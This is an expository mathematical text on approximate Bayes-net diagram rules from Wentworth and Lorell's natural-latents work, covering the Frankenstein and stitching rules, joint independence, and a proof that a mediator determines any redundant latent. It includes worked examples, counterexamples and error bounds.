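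Wentworth and Lorell recommend merging because their error bounds grow with the number of observed variables. They expect much better bounds from treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate variables. Merging cannot increase the mediation error. It also helps with the deterministic form of redundancy, since a batch leaves no more uncertainty about the latent than any single roll in it.

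The stochastic form behaves differently because it now requires leaving out a whole batch instead of one roll. By the same large-sample calculation as before, leaving out one roll in 1,000 loses about 0.004 bits of information about the bias, while leaving out half of them loses about 2.5 bits. This is consistent with the merging rule, because a merge would keep the arrows to the latent from the other 499 rolls in the omitted batch, while the batch version of redundancy has no arrow from that batch to the latent.

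### Fixing a value

Suppose Z is a root of a diagram with error ε, and someone wants to know how well the rest of the diagram holds when Z has the value z. First add arrows from Z to every other variable, which creates no loop and cannot increase the error. Every term in the error is now conditional on Z, and so is an average over Z's values:

error = Σ P(z) · error(z)

error(z) is the error of the diagram without Z, for the distribution of the other variables given Z = z. Its average over Z is at most ε, so error(z) ≤ ε/P(z). Values with an error above 10ε have a total probability of less than 10%. But no constant multiple of ε bounds error(z) for every value of every distribution, so fixing a value does not survive approximation.

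*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example that reaches the limit. X1 is a string of a million random bits sent through a channel, and X2 is the output, which equals X1 if the channel works and is a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Z records whether the channel works, and the probability that it does is 2⁻⁵⁰. The diagram X1 ← Z → X2 then has an error ε of a million bits times 2⁻⁵⁰, or just under a billionth of a bit. If Z is fixed at "works", the diagram with no arrow between X1 and X2 has an error of a million bits, which is exactly ε/P(z).

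The post uses this example to compare two agents. One is almost sure that the channel is broken, the other is almost sure that it works, and each gives the alternative a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet a latent that contains no information is very nearly natural for the first agent, while the million-bit variable X1 is very nearly natural for the second. Fifty bits of evidence would be enough to move an agent from one position to the other.

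If Z is not a root, fixing its value can also make independent variables dependent. In the XOR example, fixing B at 0 forces the coins to match. A proof therefore has to make Z a root before fixing its value, by reversing its incoming arrows and adding any arrows those reversals require.

The bound also depends on Z being in the diagram. Suppose X1 is a fair coin, and X2 either always matches it or always differs from it, with equal probability. If Z records whether they match, X1 ← Z → X2 has an error of one bit. With Z summed out, X1 and X2 are independent, and the diagram with no arrow has zero error. For either value of Z, though, the diagram with no arrow has an error of one bit, so its error for the mixture does not bound its error for the components.

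This matters for a theorem in the post *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, which asks what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The theorem concerns a mixture of distributions with weights αⱼ and a latent whose conditional distribution given the observed variables is the same in every component. For redundancy, the mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the components' errors. If the mixture's error is at most ε, component j's error is therefore at most ε/αⱼ, even though the diagram does not include Z.

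For mediation, the post also assumes that a slight shift in the weights leaves the error unchanged to first order, and derives the same bound. The matching-coins example with a constant latent, which is perfectly redundant, is a counterexample. At equal weights the mediation error is zero, and at 51 to 49 it is still only 0.0003 bits, so the assumption holds. But each component has a mediation error of one bit. The derivation goes wrong where it splits the mixture's logarithm into one logarithm per component. It averages each logarithm over its own component's distribution instead of averaging them all over the same component's distribution. The post's stronger assumption, that the error is at most ε for every choice of weights, does work because one such choice puts all the weight on a single component.

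## The Frankenstein rule: combining diagrams over the same variables

The Frankenstein rule combines two different diagrams that fit the same system well. Each new diagram takes some variables' incoming arrows from one diagram and the rest from the other. The bookkeeping theorem does not cover this step, because the theorem allows only one starting diagram. Some rules with several premises, such as Kenig and Suciu's, have no finite constant, but the Frankenstein rule does. The new diagram's error is at most the sum of the old diagrams' errors, as long as the diagrams have the same variables and a common order, meaning an ordering of the variables in which no arrow in any diagram points backwards.

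Wentworth and Lorell state the rule for any number of diagrams. If a distribution satisfies diagrams G1, …, Gm, and these share a topological order, it also satisfies any diagram in which each variable has exactly the parents it has in one of them. Different variables can get their parents from different diagrams.

### An example with three noisy bits

Let A be a fair bit. B is a copy of A that is flipped with probability 0.1, and C is a copy of B that is flipped with probability 0.1, independently of the first flip. Consider two diagrams over these variables:

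- Diagram 1 has only the arrow B → C, so it wrongly leaves A unconnected.
- Diagram 2 has the arrows A → B and A → C, so it wrongly makes C depend on A instead of B.

The order A, B, C is consistent with both diagrams. In diagram 1, B has no parents and A comes before it, so B's term in the error is I(B;A), or 0.531 bits. C's term is I(C;A|B), which is zero. In diagram 2, B's term is zero because its only predecessor, A, is its parent, and C's term is I(C;B|A), or 0.211 bits.

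A has no parents in either diagram, so only the choices for B and C matter. Apart from the original diagrams, there are two combinations:

| Diagram | B's term (bits) | C's term (bits) | Error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram 1: B → C, with A unconnected | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Diagram 2: B ← A → C | 0 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| B's parents from diagram 2, C's from diagram 1: A → B → C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
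| B's parents from diagram 1, C's from diagram 2: A → C, with B unconnected | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.742 |

One combination is the chain that generated the bits, and it holds exactly even though neither original diagram does. The other combination contains both mistakes, and its error equals the sum of the original errors.

### The proof and its two bounds

Let Y1, …, Yn be the variables in a common order, and write ε_ij for the term of variable Yi in the error of diagram Gj:

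ε_ij = I(Yi ; earlier non-parents in Gj | parents in Gj)

This term depends on the order and on Yi's own parents, but not on the arrows into any other variable, so it stays the same when Yi has the same parents in another diagram with that order.

1. For each variable Yi, choose a diagram, and call its number σ(i). Every arrow in the combined diagram comes from one of the originals, so it points forwards in the common order. The combined diagram therefore has no loop, and its error decomposes in the same order.
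2. Yi has the same parents and the same predecessors as in its chosen diagram, so its term is ε_iσ(i). The combined error is the sum of these terms over all variables.
3. None of the ε_ij is negative. Adding the terms that were not chosen gives the sum of all the diagrams' errors, so the combined error is at most that sum.

Step 3 is the simple bound, and step 2 is the finer one. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* states the finer bound for when we know only an upper limit on each term. If we know the terms themselves, the finer bound gives the error exactly.

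The simple bound can be very loose when there are many diagrams. With ten diagrams over eleven variables, it sums 110 terms, but the combined diagram uses only eleven of them. Natural-latent proofs often combine one diagram for each observed variable, so this looseness affects their final bounds.

Every combination of two diagrams has an opposite, formed by choosing the other diagram for each variable. Together the two use every term once, so their errors have the same sum as the original errors. In the example, 0 + 0.742 = 0.531 + 0.211. A combination therefore reaches the simple bound exactly when its opposite has no error.

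Choosing the parent set with the smallest error term for each variable gives a diagram at least as accurate as the best of the originals. *Ordering-Based Search* (2012) uses the same idea to learn diagrams from data. Once the order of the variables is fixed, one variable's parents do not constrain another's, so the algorithm can find the best parents for each variable separately and search over orders instead of whole diagrams. In a proof, though, one usually chooses the parents that give the diagram the required shape, even if other parents would give a smaller error.

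### Why the diagrams need a common order

The diagrams X → Y and Y → X both hold with zero error for any two variables. X has no parents in the first diagram, and Y has none in the second. Without its condition on order, the rule would let us combine these two empty parent sets and conclude that X and Y are independent. If X and Y are identical strings of k fair bits, this conclusion has an error of k bits.

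The proof fails here at step 2. X's term is zero in X → Y because X comes first, and Y's term is zero in Y → X because Y comes first, but X and Y cannot both come first in the combined diagram. The combined diagram has no arrows and therefore no loops, so checking it for loops would not reveal the mistake.

A common order exists exactly when the graph containing the arrows of all the diagrams has no directed loop. Comparing the diagrams two at a time can miss a loop. If one diagram contains X → Y, another Y → Z and a third Z → X, each pair may have a common order, but the three together do not.

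Reversing covered arrows sometimes removes a conflict, and it leaves each diagram's error unchanged. For example, reversing Y → X gives a second copy of X → Y, and combining the two copies yields only X → Y, so the false conclusion no longer follows. The finer bound then requires recalculating each variable's term, as it does after re-rooting.

Two premises of Kenig and Suciu's four-variable rule are that C and D are independent given A, and that they are independent given B. Drawn over all four variables, each premise links every pair except C and D. In the diagram for the first premise, there must be an arrow from A to C or to D, since otherwise A would be a collider. In the diagram for the second, A is a child of both C and D. So A has to come before at least one of them in the first diagram and after both in the second. Covered reversals cannot remove this conflict, because they preserve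 colliders with unlinked parents. The Frankenstein rule therefore does not apply to these premises, which is consistent with the four-variable rule having no finite constant.

Even when the diagrams share an order, each variable must take its whole parent set from one diagram. For example, the two stochastic redundancy diagrams for a latent Λ are X1 → X2 → Λ and X2 → X1 → Λ. Re-rooting the second at X1 lets both use the order X1, X2, Λ. The combined diagram can then give Λ either X1 or X2 as its parent, but it can't leave Λ with no parents by taking the intersection of those two parent sets, because that intersection-like step has no error bound.

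### Why the variables must be the same

In the XOR example, A and C are independent fair coins and B is 1 when they differ. The diagram over only A and B with no arrows has zero error, and so does the one over only B and C. Since neither has arrows, they don't conflict about the order of the variables. But combining them would give a diagram over all three variables with no arrows, which requires A, B and C to be mutually independent and has an error of one bit.

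In the diagram over B and C, C's term is I(C;B), which is zero. If A is added before C, the term becomes I(C;A,B), which is one bit because A and B together determine C. A diagram that lacks a variable does not show how the others depend on it, so its terms cannot simply be moved to a larger diagram.

We can first add the missing variables, using the previous section's rule that gives a new variable arrows from all the existing ones. This produces A → C ← B and B → A ← C, both with zero error. A comes before C in the first diagram and after it in the second. Covered reversals cannot remove this conflict because the collider's parents are unlinked in both diagrams, so the false conclusion no longer follows.

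If the missing variables can come last in a common order, adding them is enough. Suppose one diagram covers A, B and C, another covers only A and B, and the order A, B, C is consistent with both. The rule applies once C is added to the smaller diagram with arrows from A and B. Other cases may need the stitching rule, which uses a blanket condition to combine diagrams over different variables.

The requirement is easy to miss because *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* leaves it implicit. A reader, Oli, at first tried to combine two diagrams, each missing a different latent, and suspected that the Frankenstein rule was invalid before tracing the problem to the missing variables.

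### Joint independence

Suppose someone rolls three dice. The first roll is independent of the other two taken together, and the same is true of the second and of the third. Then all three are jointly independent, meaning that their joint distribution is the product of their individual distributions. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* calls this the joint independence rule and gives it a bound. For n variables, let ε_i be the information that Xi shares with all the others:

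ε_i = I(Xi ; all other variables)

Then the diagram with no arrows has an error of at most ε_1 + … + ε_n.

Each premise must concern one variable and all the others together. In the XOR example, every pair of variables is independent, but the three are not jointly independent. Each ε_i in this example is one bit, because any two of the variables determine the third.

The post leaves the proof as an exercise in using the Frankenstein rule. It draws the premise for Xi as a diagram with two unconnected nodes, one for Xi and one for all the other variables. The main work is to give these diagrams the same variables and a common order:

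1. Expand the node for the other variables into a complete subgraph, which leaves the error at ε_i.
2. Direct the arrows in every subgraph from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. No arrow enters the subgraph from outside, so this does not change the error. The order X1, …, Xn now suits all n diagrams.
3. Take the parents of each Xi from the diagram for its own premise, where it has none. The result is a diagram with no arrows, and the simple bound gives Σ ε_i.

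Step 2 prevents a mistake that can happen even with three dice. If the arrow between the other two dice is X2 → X3 in the first diagram, X3 → X1 in the second and X1 → X2 in the third, the three arrows form a loop. One could then put the unconnected die first in each diagram's ordering, which makes that die's term zero. Adding the three zeros would seem to prove that any three dice are exactly independent.

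The finer bound, calculated in the common order, gives the true error:

error = Σᵢ I(Xi ; X1, …, Xi−1)

This quantity is the total correlation of the variables, which is the KL divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the individual distributions (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2018, *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes*). This divergence is the error of a diagram with no arrows.

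### How far the sum is from the true error

One term of Σ ε_i is always unnecessary. In the formula for the true error, X1 contributes zero because nothing comes before it. Every other Xi contributes at most ε_i, because it shares no more information with the earlier variables than with all the others. So the error is at most ε_2 + … + ε_n. Since the numbering is arbitrary, we can number the variable with the largest ε_i first and drop that term.

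For two variables, this halves the bound. ε_1, ε_2 and the true error all equal the mutual information I(X1;X2), so the sum ε_1 + ε_2 is twice the true error.

For more variables, the ε_i alone cannot give a better upper bound. If the variables are n identical fair bits, any one of them determines the others, so every ε_i is one bit and the bound with one term dropped is n − 1 bits. The true error is also n − 1 bits, because the individual entropies add up to n bits and the joint entropy is one bit.

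In a second system, the n bits are drawn uniformly from all strings with an even sum. Each bit Xi is fair and the other n − 1 bits again determine it, so every ε_i is still one bit. But the joint entropy is n − 1 bits, so the true error is only one bit. For a thousand bits, the true error is one bit here and 999 bits in the first system, even though every ε_i is the same.

The difference comes from where the errors fall in the n starting diagrams. With identical bits, the diagram for Xi has its error on Xi, except that the diagram for X1 has its error on X2. The combined diagram therefore includes every error but one. With parity, all n diagrams have their error on Xn, because no variable is predictable until all the others are known. The combined diagram takes Xn's parents from only one of these diagrams, so it includes the error only once.

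The same contrast appears when the errors are small. The table gives four cases with ten bits each. In the last case, the sum of the bits is even with probability 0.6, and all strings with the same parity are equally likely.

| Ten bits | Each ε_i (bits) | Σ ε_i (bits) | One term dropped (bits) | True error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fair bits | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum always even | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
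| Identical bits, equal to 1 with probability 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sum even with probability 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.029 |

The exact gap between the simple bound and the true error is a known quantity, the dual total correlation. It is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each variable once all the others are known:

Σ ε_i − error = H(X1, …, Xn) − Σᵢ H(Xi | all other variables)

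*Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) proves this identity and shows that the true error and the gap are each at least the largest ε_i. So the true error lies between the largest ε_i and the sum of the others. It equals the lower limit in the parity example and the upper limit in the identical-bits example.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, show that these two examples are the only extremes. For n bits, with n at least 3, the true error minus the gap is always between 2 − n and n − 2. It equals n − 2 only for identical fair bits and 2 − n only for otherwise random bits with a parity constraint.

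Sometimes we can tell in advance that the gap is small. Austin shows that if the variables are independent given a latent with k possible values, the gap is at most log₂ k bits. For example, if a coin has one of two possible biases and someone tosses it 1,000 times, the sum of the 1,000 values of ε_i exceeds the true error by at most one bit. A large gap requires dependence that no latent with few values can explain, as in the parity example.

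Another of Kenig's theorems also applies to premises of this kind. If a set of unconditional independences implies that two groups of variables are independent given a third, the error of that conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' errors times the product of the two groups' sizes. For two groups of five dice each, that factor is 25. But if the premises are that each die is independent of all the others, the joint independence rule gives a factor of 1. The diagram with no arrows d-separates any two groups given any third, so the groups' conditional mutual information is at most that diagram's error, which is at most Σ ε_i.

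The rule also has a conditional version that is useful for latents. In this version, each ε_i is I(Xi ; all other observed variables | Λ), and Λ comes first in the common order, with arrows to all the observed variables. The same steps then give the mediation diagram, in which Λ is the only parent of each Xi, with an error of at most the sum of all the ε_i except the largest. One can therefore establish approximate mediation by checking that each observed variable is approximately independent of all the others given the latent. For example, if each of 1,000 die rolls shares at most a millionth of a bit of information with the other 999 once the die's bias is known, the mediation error is at most 0.000999 bits.

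## Stitching: combining diagrams that share only some variables

The Frankenstein rule combines only diagrams with the same variables, but models of two parts of a system usually overlap only where the parts meet. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of one diagram for a controller's internals and another for its environment, both of which include the sensors and actuators. The stitching rule joins two such diagrams into one. The joined diagram's error is at most the sum of the two diagrams' errors, plus the information that the controller's internals and the environment share beyond what the sensors and actuators account for.

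### The rule

Let Y be the group of variables that appear in both diagrams, X the group that appears only in the first, and Z the group that appears only in the second. Each diagram describes a marginal of the same distribution P(X,Y,Z). The rule has three premises about P:

- P satisfies the diagram over X and Y with error ε_XY.
- P satisfies the diagram over Y and Z with error ε_ZY.
- X and Z are independent given Y, with error ε_blanket = I(X;Z|Y). This is the blanket condition, and its diagram is X ← Y → Z.

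Stitching also requires that the diagrams have a common order and that no shared variable has a parent in X in one diagram and a parent in Z in the other.

In the stitched diagram, variables in X keep their parents from the first diagram and variables in Z keep theirs from the second. A shared variable takes its parents from the first diagram if it has a parent in X, from the second if it has a parent in Z, and from either one otherwise. The stitched diagram's error is at most ε_XY + ε_ZY + ε_blanket.

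Take a thermostat that reads the temperature, updates its controller, sets the heater and later reads the temperature again. The two readings and the heater setting are shared. The controller's state belongs only to the first diagram and the room's actual temperature only to the second:

- reading 1 → controller → heater → reading 2
- reading 1 → heater → room → reading 2

The heater has the controller as a parent in the first diagram, so it follows that diagram. Reading 2 follows the second because its parent there is the room. The result is a single chain:

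reading 1 → controller → heater → room → reading 2

The blanket condition requires the controller's state to carry no information about the room beyond what the readings and the heater setting provide. It could fail if the controller also received a signal from a window sensor that both models left out.

### The proof

Write G_XY for the product of P's conditionals along the first diagram, and G_YZ for the product along the second.

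1. The blanket diagram's product, P(X|Y) · P(Y) · P(Z|Y), equals P(X,Y) · P(Y,Z) / P(Y). Hence:

   ε_blanket = E[ log₂ P(X,Y,Z) · P(Y) / (P(X,Y) · P(Y,Z)) ]

2. The other two errors are E[ log₂ P(X,Y)/G_XY ] and E[ log₂ P(Y,Z)/G_YZ ]. Add all three, and P(X,Y) and P(Y,Z) cancel:

   ε_XY + ε_ZY + ε_blanket = E[ log₂ P(X,Y,Z) · P(Y) / (G_XY · G_YZ) ]

3. The product G_XY · G_YZ contains one factor for each variable in X or Z, but two for each shared variable. One of those two factors has the parents that the variable keeps in the stitched diagram. Collect these factors, together with those for X and Z, into S. The leftover factors, one per shared variable, form L.

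4. Since G_XY · G_YZ = S · L, the logarithm splits:

   ε_XY + ε_ZY + ε_blanket = E[ log₂ P(X,Y,Z)/S ] + E[ log₂ P(Y)/L ]

5. E[ log₂ P(X,Y,Z)/S ] is the stitched diagram's error. The leftover term, E[ log₂ P(Y)/L ], is not negative, so dropping it gives the bound.

Step 5 needs both conditions on the arrows. An expected log-ratio can be negative unless the denominator is a probability distribution over the right variables. The expression in step 2 is only an expected log-ratio, because G_XY · G_YZ / P(Y) need not sum to 1. The parent condition ensures that only shared variables appear in L. If a shared variable follows the first diagram, its leftover factor comes from the second, where it has no parent in Z. The same holds with the diagrams swapped.

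The common order ensures that L sums to 1. The last shared variable in the order appears only in its own factor, which sums to 1, so summing over that variable removes the factor. The same step then works for the variable before it, and so on. L is therefore the product for an ordinary diagram over Y, and the leftover term is that diagram's error, which is a KL divergence. The common order also keeps the stitched diagram free of loops.

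Keeping the leftover term gives an exact formula:

stitched error = ε_XY + ε_ZY + ε_blanket − error of the leftover diagram

For the thermostat, the leftover diagram is reading 1 → heater → reading 2, with error I(reading 1; reading 2 | heater). This error is positive if the room is still warm from earlier, because reading 1 then helps predict reading 2 even when we know the heater setting. Both starting diagrams omit that dependence, so the sum of their errors counts it twice. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* describes the bound as a little loose, and the leftover diagram's error is exactly how loose it is.

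### When the arrows conflict

Let X, Y and Z be three copies of one fair bit. The diagrams X → Y and Z → Y both have zero error, and the blanket condition also holds with zero error, because Y determines both other variables. The order X, Z, Y is consistent with both diagrams. But Y has a parent in each diagram, which the rule forbids.

If Y keeps only X as its parent, Z has no arrows, and the stitched diagram has an error of one bit. If Y keeps both parents, the diagram X → Y ← Z requires X and Z to be independent, which also gives an error of one bit. The proof fails for the single-parent version because the leftover factor, P(Y|Z), contains a variable from outside Y. The leftover term is then −I(Y;Z), or −1 bit, and dropping it hides the whole error.

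A covered reversal solves the problem here. Reversing X → Y leaves Z as Y's only parent, and stitching then gives Z → Y → X, which has zero error.

The same failure can occur when the diagrams have no common variable order, as with the Frankenstein rule. If Y1 and Y2 are identical fair bits, and one diagram contains Y1 → Y2 and the other Y2 → Y1, the leftover factors can be P(Y2|Y1) and P(Y1|Y2). Their product is 1 for each of the two possible outcomes, so it sums to 2 and the leftover term is again −1 bit. The orders can also conflict because of variables the diagrams don't share, as when one contains Y1 → X → Y2 and the other Y2 → Z → Y1.

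Researchers who divide large expert systems into smaller networks use the same conditions. *Exploring Localization in Bayesian Networks for Large Expert Systems* (2013) calls the shared variables a d-sepset if each has all its parents in one of the two networks. *Inference in Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks with Extended Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) states that, if the union of the two networks has no loop, the shared variables d-separate the remaining variables of one network from those of the other exactly when they form a d-sepset.

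In that work, the smaller networks together define the distribution, so the blanket condition follows from their arrows. A natural-latent proof instead starts from a given distribution. Two diagrams with compatible arrows can both hold for that distribution while X and Z depend on each other in a way that neither diagram covers, so the blanket condition has to be a separate premise.

The d-separation result also gives a lower bound. In any stitched diagram that meets the two arrow conditions, Y d-separates X from Z. By the bound on independences read off a diagram, the stitched error is then at least I(X;Z|Y):

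ε_blanket ≤ stitched error ≤ ε_XY + ε_ZY + ε_blanket

No better proof could therefore remove ε_blanket from the bound. If both starting diagrams hold exactly, the stitched error equals ε_blanket.

### What goes wrong without the blanket condition

In the simplest counterexample, Y is constant, X is a fair bit, and Z equals X. The diagram over X and Y with no arrows has zero error, and so does the one over Y and Z. Stitching them gives a diagram with no arrows, which requires X and Z to be independent and has an error of one bit. If X and Z are instead identical strings of k fair bits, the error is k bits, while both starting errors remain zero.

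A dependence between X and Z is easy to detect in this example, but it can be harder to detect when the variables outside the overlap are two agents' latents. Let X1, X2 and M be independent fair bits, and let N = X1 XOR M. Both agents share the observables X1 and X2, but one uses the latent M and the other uses N.

| Diagram | Error as mutual information | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| X1 ← M → X2 (M mediates) | I(X1;X2\|M) | 0 |
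| X1 → X2 → N (N is redundant) | I(N;X1\|X2) | 0 |
| X2 → X1 → N (N is redundant) | I(N;X2\|X1) | 0 |
| M ← (X1,X2) → N (blanket condition) | I(M;N\|X1,X2) | 1 |
| N ← M → (X1,X2) (M mediates between N and the observables) | I(N;X1,X2\|M) | 1 |

N is in effect X1 encrypted with the one-time key M. Neither M nor N alone reveals anything about the observables, so each latent satisfies its own diagrams exactly, but together they reveal X1. The main proof in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* uses stitching to help derive the conclusion in the last row, which is wrong by a full bit without the blanket condition. M and N are independent of each other, so checking whether they are correlated would not reveal the problem. One has to check whether they are independent given the observables.

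How strong an assumption the blanket condition is depends on what the latents are. If Alice's model provides only P(M|X) and Bob's only P(N|X), the way M and N vary together is still unspecified, so one can draw each latent independently given the observables, which makes the condition exactly true. But if M and N are physical quantities that already have a joint distribution, the condition is a factual claim that may be false. The post assumes that only the shared observables connect the agents' latents, and it calls its motivations for the premises "kinda-toy".

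If the observables determine a latent, the condition doesn't have to be assumed separately, because I(M;N|X) ≤ H(N|X). In the deterministic case, Wentworth and Lorell replace stitching with the Dangly Bit Lemma.

### Oli's reduction to the Frankenstein rule

In the comments on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Oli argued that stitching is several applications of the Frankenstein rule in disguise, once node introduction has given the diagrams the same variables. Oli worked this out for the step in which the post's main proof uses stitching. With two observables, that step combines X1 ← M → X2, with error ε_M, and X1 → X2 → N, with error ε_N. The argument runs as follows:

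1. Add M to the N-diagram as the last variable, with arrows from X1, X2 and N. The error remains ε_N.
2. Expand the observables in the blanket diagram into X1 → X2. Both M and N now have X1 and X2 as parents, and the error remains ε_blanket.
3. Combine these two diagrams in the order X1, X2, N, M. Take N's parent, X2, from the N-diagram, and M's parents, X1 and X2, from the blanket diagram. The error is at most ε_N + ε_blanket.
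4. X1, X2 and M now form a complete subgraph that no outside arrow enters, so M can move to the front at no cost.
5. Add N to the M-diagram as the last variable, with arrows from M, X1 and X2. The error remains ε_M.
6. Combine the results of steps 4 and 5 in the order M, X1, X2, N. The observables take M as their parent and N takes X2.

The final diagram has the arrows M → X1, M → X2 and X2 → N. Its error is at most ε_M + ε_N + ε_blanket, the same bound that stitching gives. The bound is exact here because the leftover diagram, X1 → X2, has no error.

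Oli only sketched a proof of the general rule and marked one step as a "handwave". The sketch expands the blanket diagram, adds Z at the end of the first diagram and X at the end of the second, then repeatedly rearranges and combines the results. The unproved step concerns systems where variables from the two sides alternate in the common order.

The thermostat is such a system. Node introduction puts the room after reading 2, but the stitched chain puts it before. Moving the room forward requires reversing an arrow, and if that arrow is not covered, reversing it requires extra arrows, which weaken the diagram. Oli expected there would always be enough connections to move the variables where they need to go, but did not prove it. After the mistake in the reordering rule was discovered, Oli wrote that working through the corrected rule would probably settle whether the sketch is right.

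For the thermostat itself, one can complete the reduction by using the controller's diagram twice:

1. Combine the controller's diagram with the blanket diagram. The result implies that the controller is independent of the room and reading 2, given reading 1 and the heater setting.
2. Use this to attach the controller to the room's diagram, with reading 1 and the heater as its parents.
3. Reverse the arrow from the heater to the controller. This gives the required chain plus an unwanted arrow from reading 1 to the heater.
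4. Use the controller's diagram again to remove the unwanted arrow.

Adding whole-diagram errors along this route gives 2ε_XY + ε_ZY + ε_blanket, which has one more ε_XY than the stitching bound. So even where a reduction works, it may not reproduce that bound unless we track errors variable by variable. Stitching is valid regardless, because the direct proof applies to any common order, including those in which the two sides alternate.

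### The attempt to drop the blanket condition

Oli then suggested that the main proof might not need the blanket condition. Without it, one cannot remove the arrow between M and N, but the proof adds such an arrow in its next step. It seemed enough to introduce each latent into the other's diagram, rearrange the arrows until the orders matched, and apply the Frankenstein rule.

The rearrangement starts from the N-diagram with M added last and reverses the arrow N → M. The reordering rule that Wentworth and Lorell later withdrew allowed this, but the reversal destroys a collider because M also has X1 as a parent and N does not.

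In the XOR example, the diagram has zero error before the reversal. Afterwards, N's parents are X2 and M, and N's term in the error is I(N;X1|X2,M), which is one bit. Adding an arrow from X1 to N would make the reversal valid, but the diagram would then link every pair of variables and no longer contain the premise that N is redundant.

Wentworth's counterexample in the thread uses longer strings, so that the latents also contain something the observables share. X1 and X2 are bit strings with the same first bit and otherwise independent bits. M contains that shared bit and random bits of its own. N also contains the shared bit, and each of its other bits is the XOR of a random bit from M with an unshared bit from X1 or X2. M makes the observables independent, and either observable alone gives as much information about N as both together. But given M, each of N's other bits reveals one more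 bit of the observables.

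## A full proof with its errors: a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem about natural latents is that if M is a mediator and N is a redundant latent over the same observed variables, then M carries all the information about those variables that N does. Intuitively, the observed variables can share information only through M, and N contains only shared information, so N's content must have come through M.

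Wentworth and Lorell have proved two versions of the theorem. The stochastic version, from 2023, uses stitching and needs the blanket condition. The deterministic version, from 2024, needs neither, and its error bound does not grow with the number of observed variables.

### The stochastic version

Let X be the whole group of observed variables X1, …, Xn, and let X₋ᵢ be all of them except Xi. The theorem has three premises:

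- Mediation: M points to every Xi, and there are no other arrows. The error is ε_med.
- Redundancy: for each i, N is independent of Xi given X₋ᵢ. The error is ε_red,i = I(N;Xi|X₋ᵢ).
- The blanket condition: M and N are independent given X. The error is ε_blanket = I(M;N|X).

The conclusion is the diagram N → M → X, and its error has the following bound:

I(N;X|M) ≤ n(ε_med + ε_blanket) + Σ ε_red,i

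The chain rule for mutual information is enough to prove this.

1. Expand I(N; Xi,M | X₋ᵢ) in two ways. Taking Xi first gives I(N;Xi|X₋ᵢ) + I(N;M|X), which is ε_red,i + ε_blanket. Taking M first gives I(N;M|X₋ᵢ) + I(N;Xi|M,X₋ᵢ). Neither of these last two terms is negative, so I(N;Xi|M,X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε_red,i + ε_blanket.
2. The mediation diagram makes Xi independent of X₋ᵢ given M, so I(Xi;X₋ᵢ|M) ≤ ε_med. Adding this to the result of step 1 gives I(Xi; N,X₋ᵢ | M) ≤ ε_med + ε_red,i + ε_blanket.
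3. The quantity to bound, I(N;X|M), is the sum over i of I(N; Xi | M, X1, …, Xi−1). Each term is at most I(Xi; N,X₋ᵢ | M), because the chain rule expansion of the latter contains it. Summing the bound from step 2 over all n variables gives the theorem.

### The same proof in diagrams

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* proves the theorem by rewriting diagrams. The first three steps in the table produce one diagram for each observed variable Xi, and the fourth combines all n diagrams.

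| Step | Rule | Diagram after the step | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stitching across X | M → every observed variable; X₋ᵢ → N | ε_med + ε_red,i + ε_blanket |
| 2 | Adding arrows | The same, with M → N and arrows among the members of X₋ᵢ | I(Xi; N,X₋ᵢ\|M) |
| 3 | Reordering | N → M → Xi; N and M both → X₋ᵢ | I(Xi; N,X₋ᵢ\|M) |
| 4 | Frankenstein rule | N → M; M → every observed variable | ε_med + I(N;X\|M) |
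| 5 | Merging X into one node | N → M → X | I(N;X\|M) |

The stitching error is exact because the leftover diagram covers only the observed variables and links all of them, so it has no error. Adding arrows then lowers the error to the quantity that step 2 of the chain-rule proof bounds. Step 4 takes the parents of each Xi from the diagram made for that Xi, where its only parent is M. The simple Frankenstein bound limits the error to the sum of the n errors from step 3, which introduces the factor n.

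The last row improves the bound slightly. Merging the observed variables removes exactly ε_med from the error, so one of the n copies of ε_med is unnecessary:

I(N;X|M) ≤ (n−1)ε_med + n·ε_blanket + Σ ε_red,i

Step 3 originally relied on the reordering rule that was later withdrawn. The corrected rule allows reordering a complete subgraph without adding error if no arrow enters it from outside. After step 2, M, N and the members of X₋ᵢ form such a subgraph, because an arrow joins every pair of them and the only other arrow goes out from M to Xᵢ. Their factors therefore multiply to P(M,N,X₋ᵢ), which we can factorize with N first, M second and the others in index order.

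The arrow from M to N in step 2 may look arbitrary. In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post about natural latents, a reader asked where it came from and whether adding it was the "lossiest" step in the proof. Two observed variables are enough to show why the proof needs it. Without that arrow, the stitched diagrams are trees, and re-rooting them at N gives:

- N → X2 → M → X1
- N → X1 → M → X2

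M comes after X2 in one diagram and before X2 in the other, so the Frankenstein rule does not apply. With the extra arrow, both diagrams can use the order N, M, X1, X2.

Adding the arrow gives up the strong claim that N depends on M only through X₋ᵢ. But it reduces the error by only I(N;M|X₋ᵢ), which is at most ε_red,i + ε_blanket by step 1 of the chain-rule proof. The loss, measured in bits, is therefore small whenever the premises nearly hold.

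### The factor n is not an artefact

A better proof could not remove the growth with n from the stochastic version. Let the observed variables be n bits, drawn uniformly from all strings with an even sum. Let M be a constant and let N be the whole string.

N is exactly redundant, because any n − 1 of the bits determine the last one. The blanket condition also holds exactly, because a constant shares no information with anything. The mediation error is one bit, the total correlation of the string. But N determines the whole string and M gives no information about it, so the error in the conclusion is n − 1 bits, exactly the improved bound. For a string of 1,000 bits, the premises have one bit of error and the conclusion has 999.

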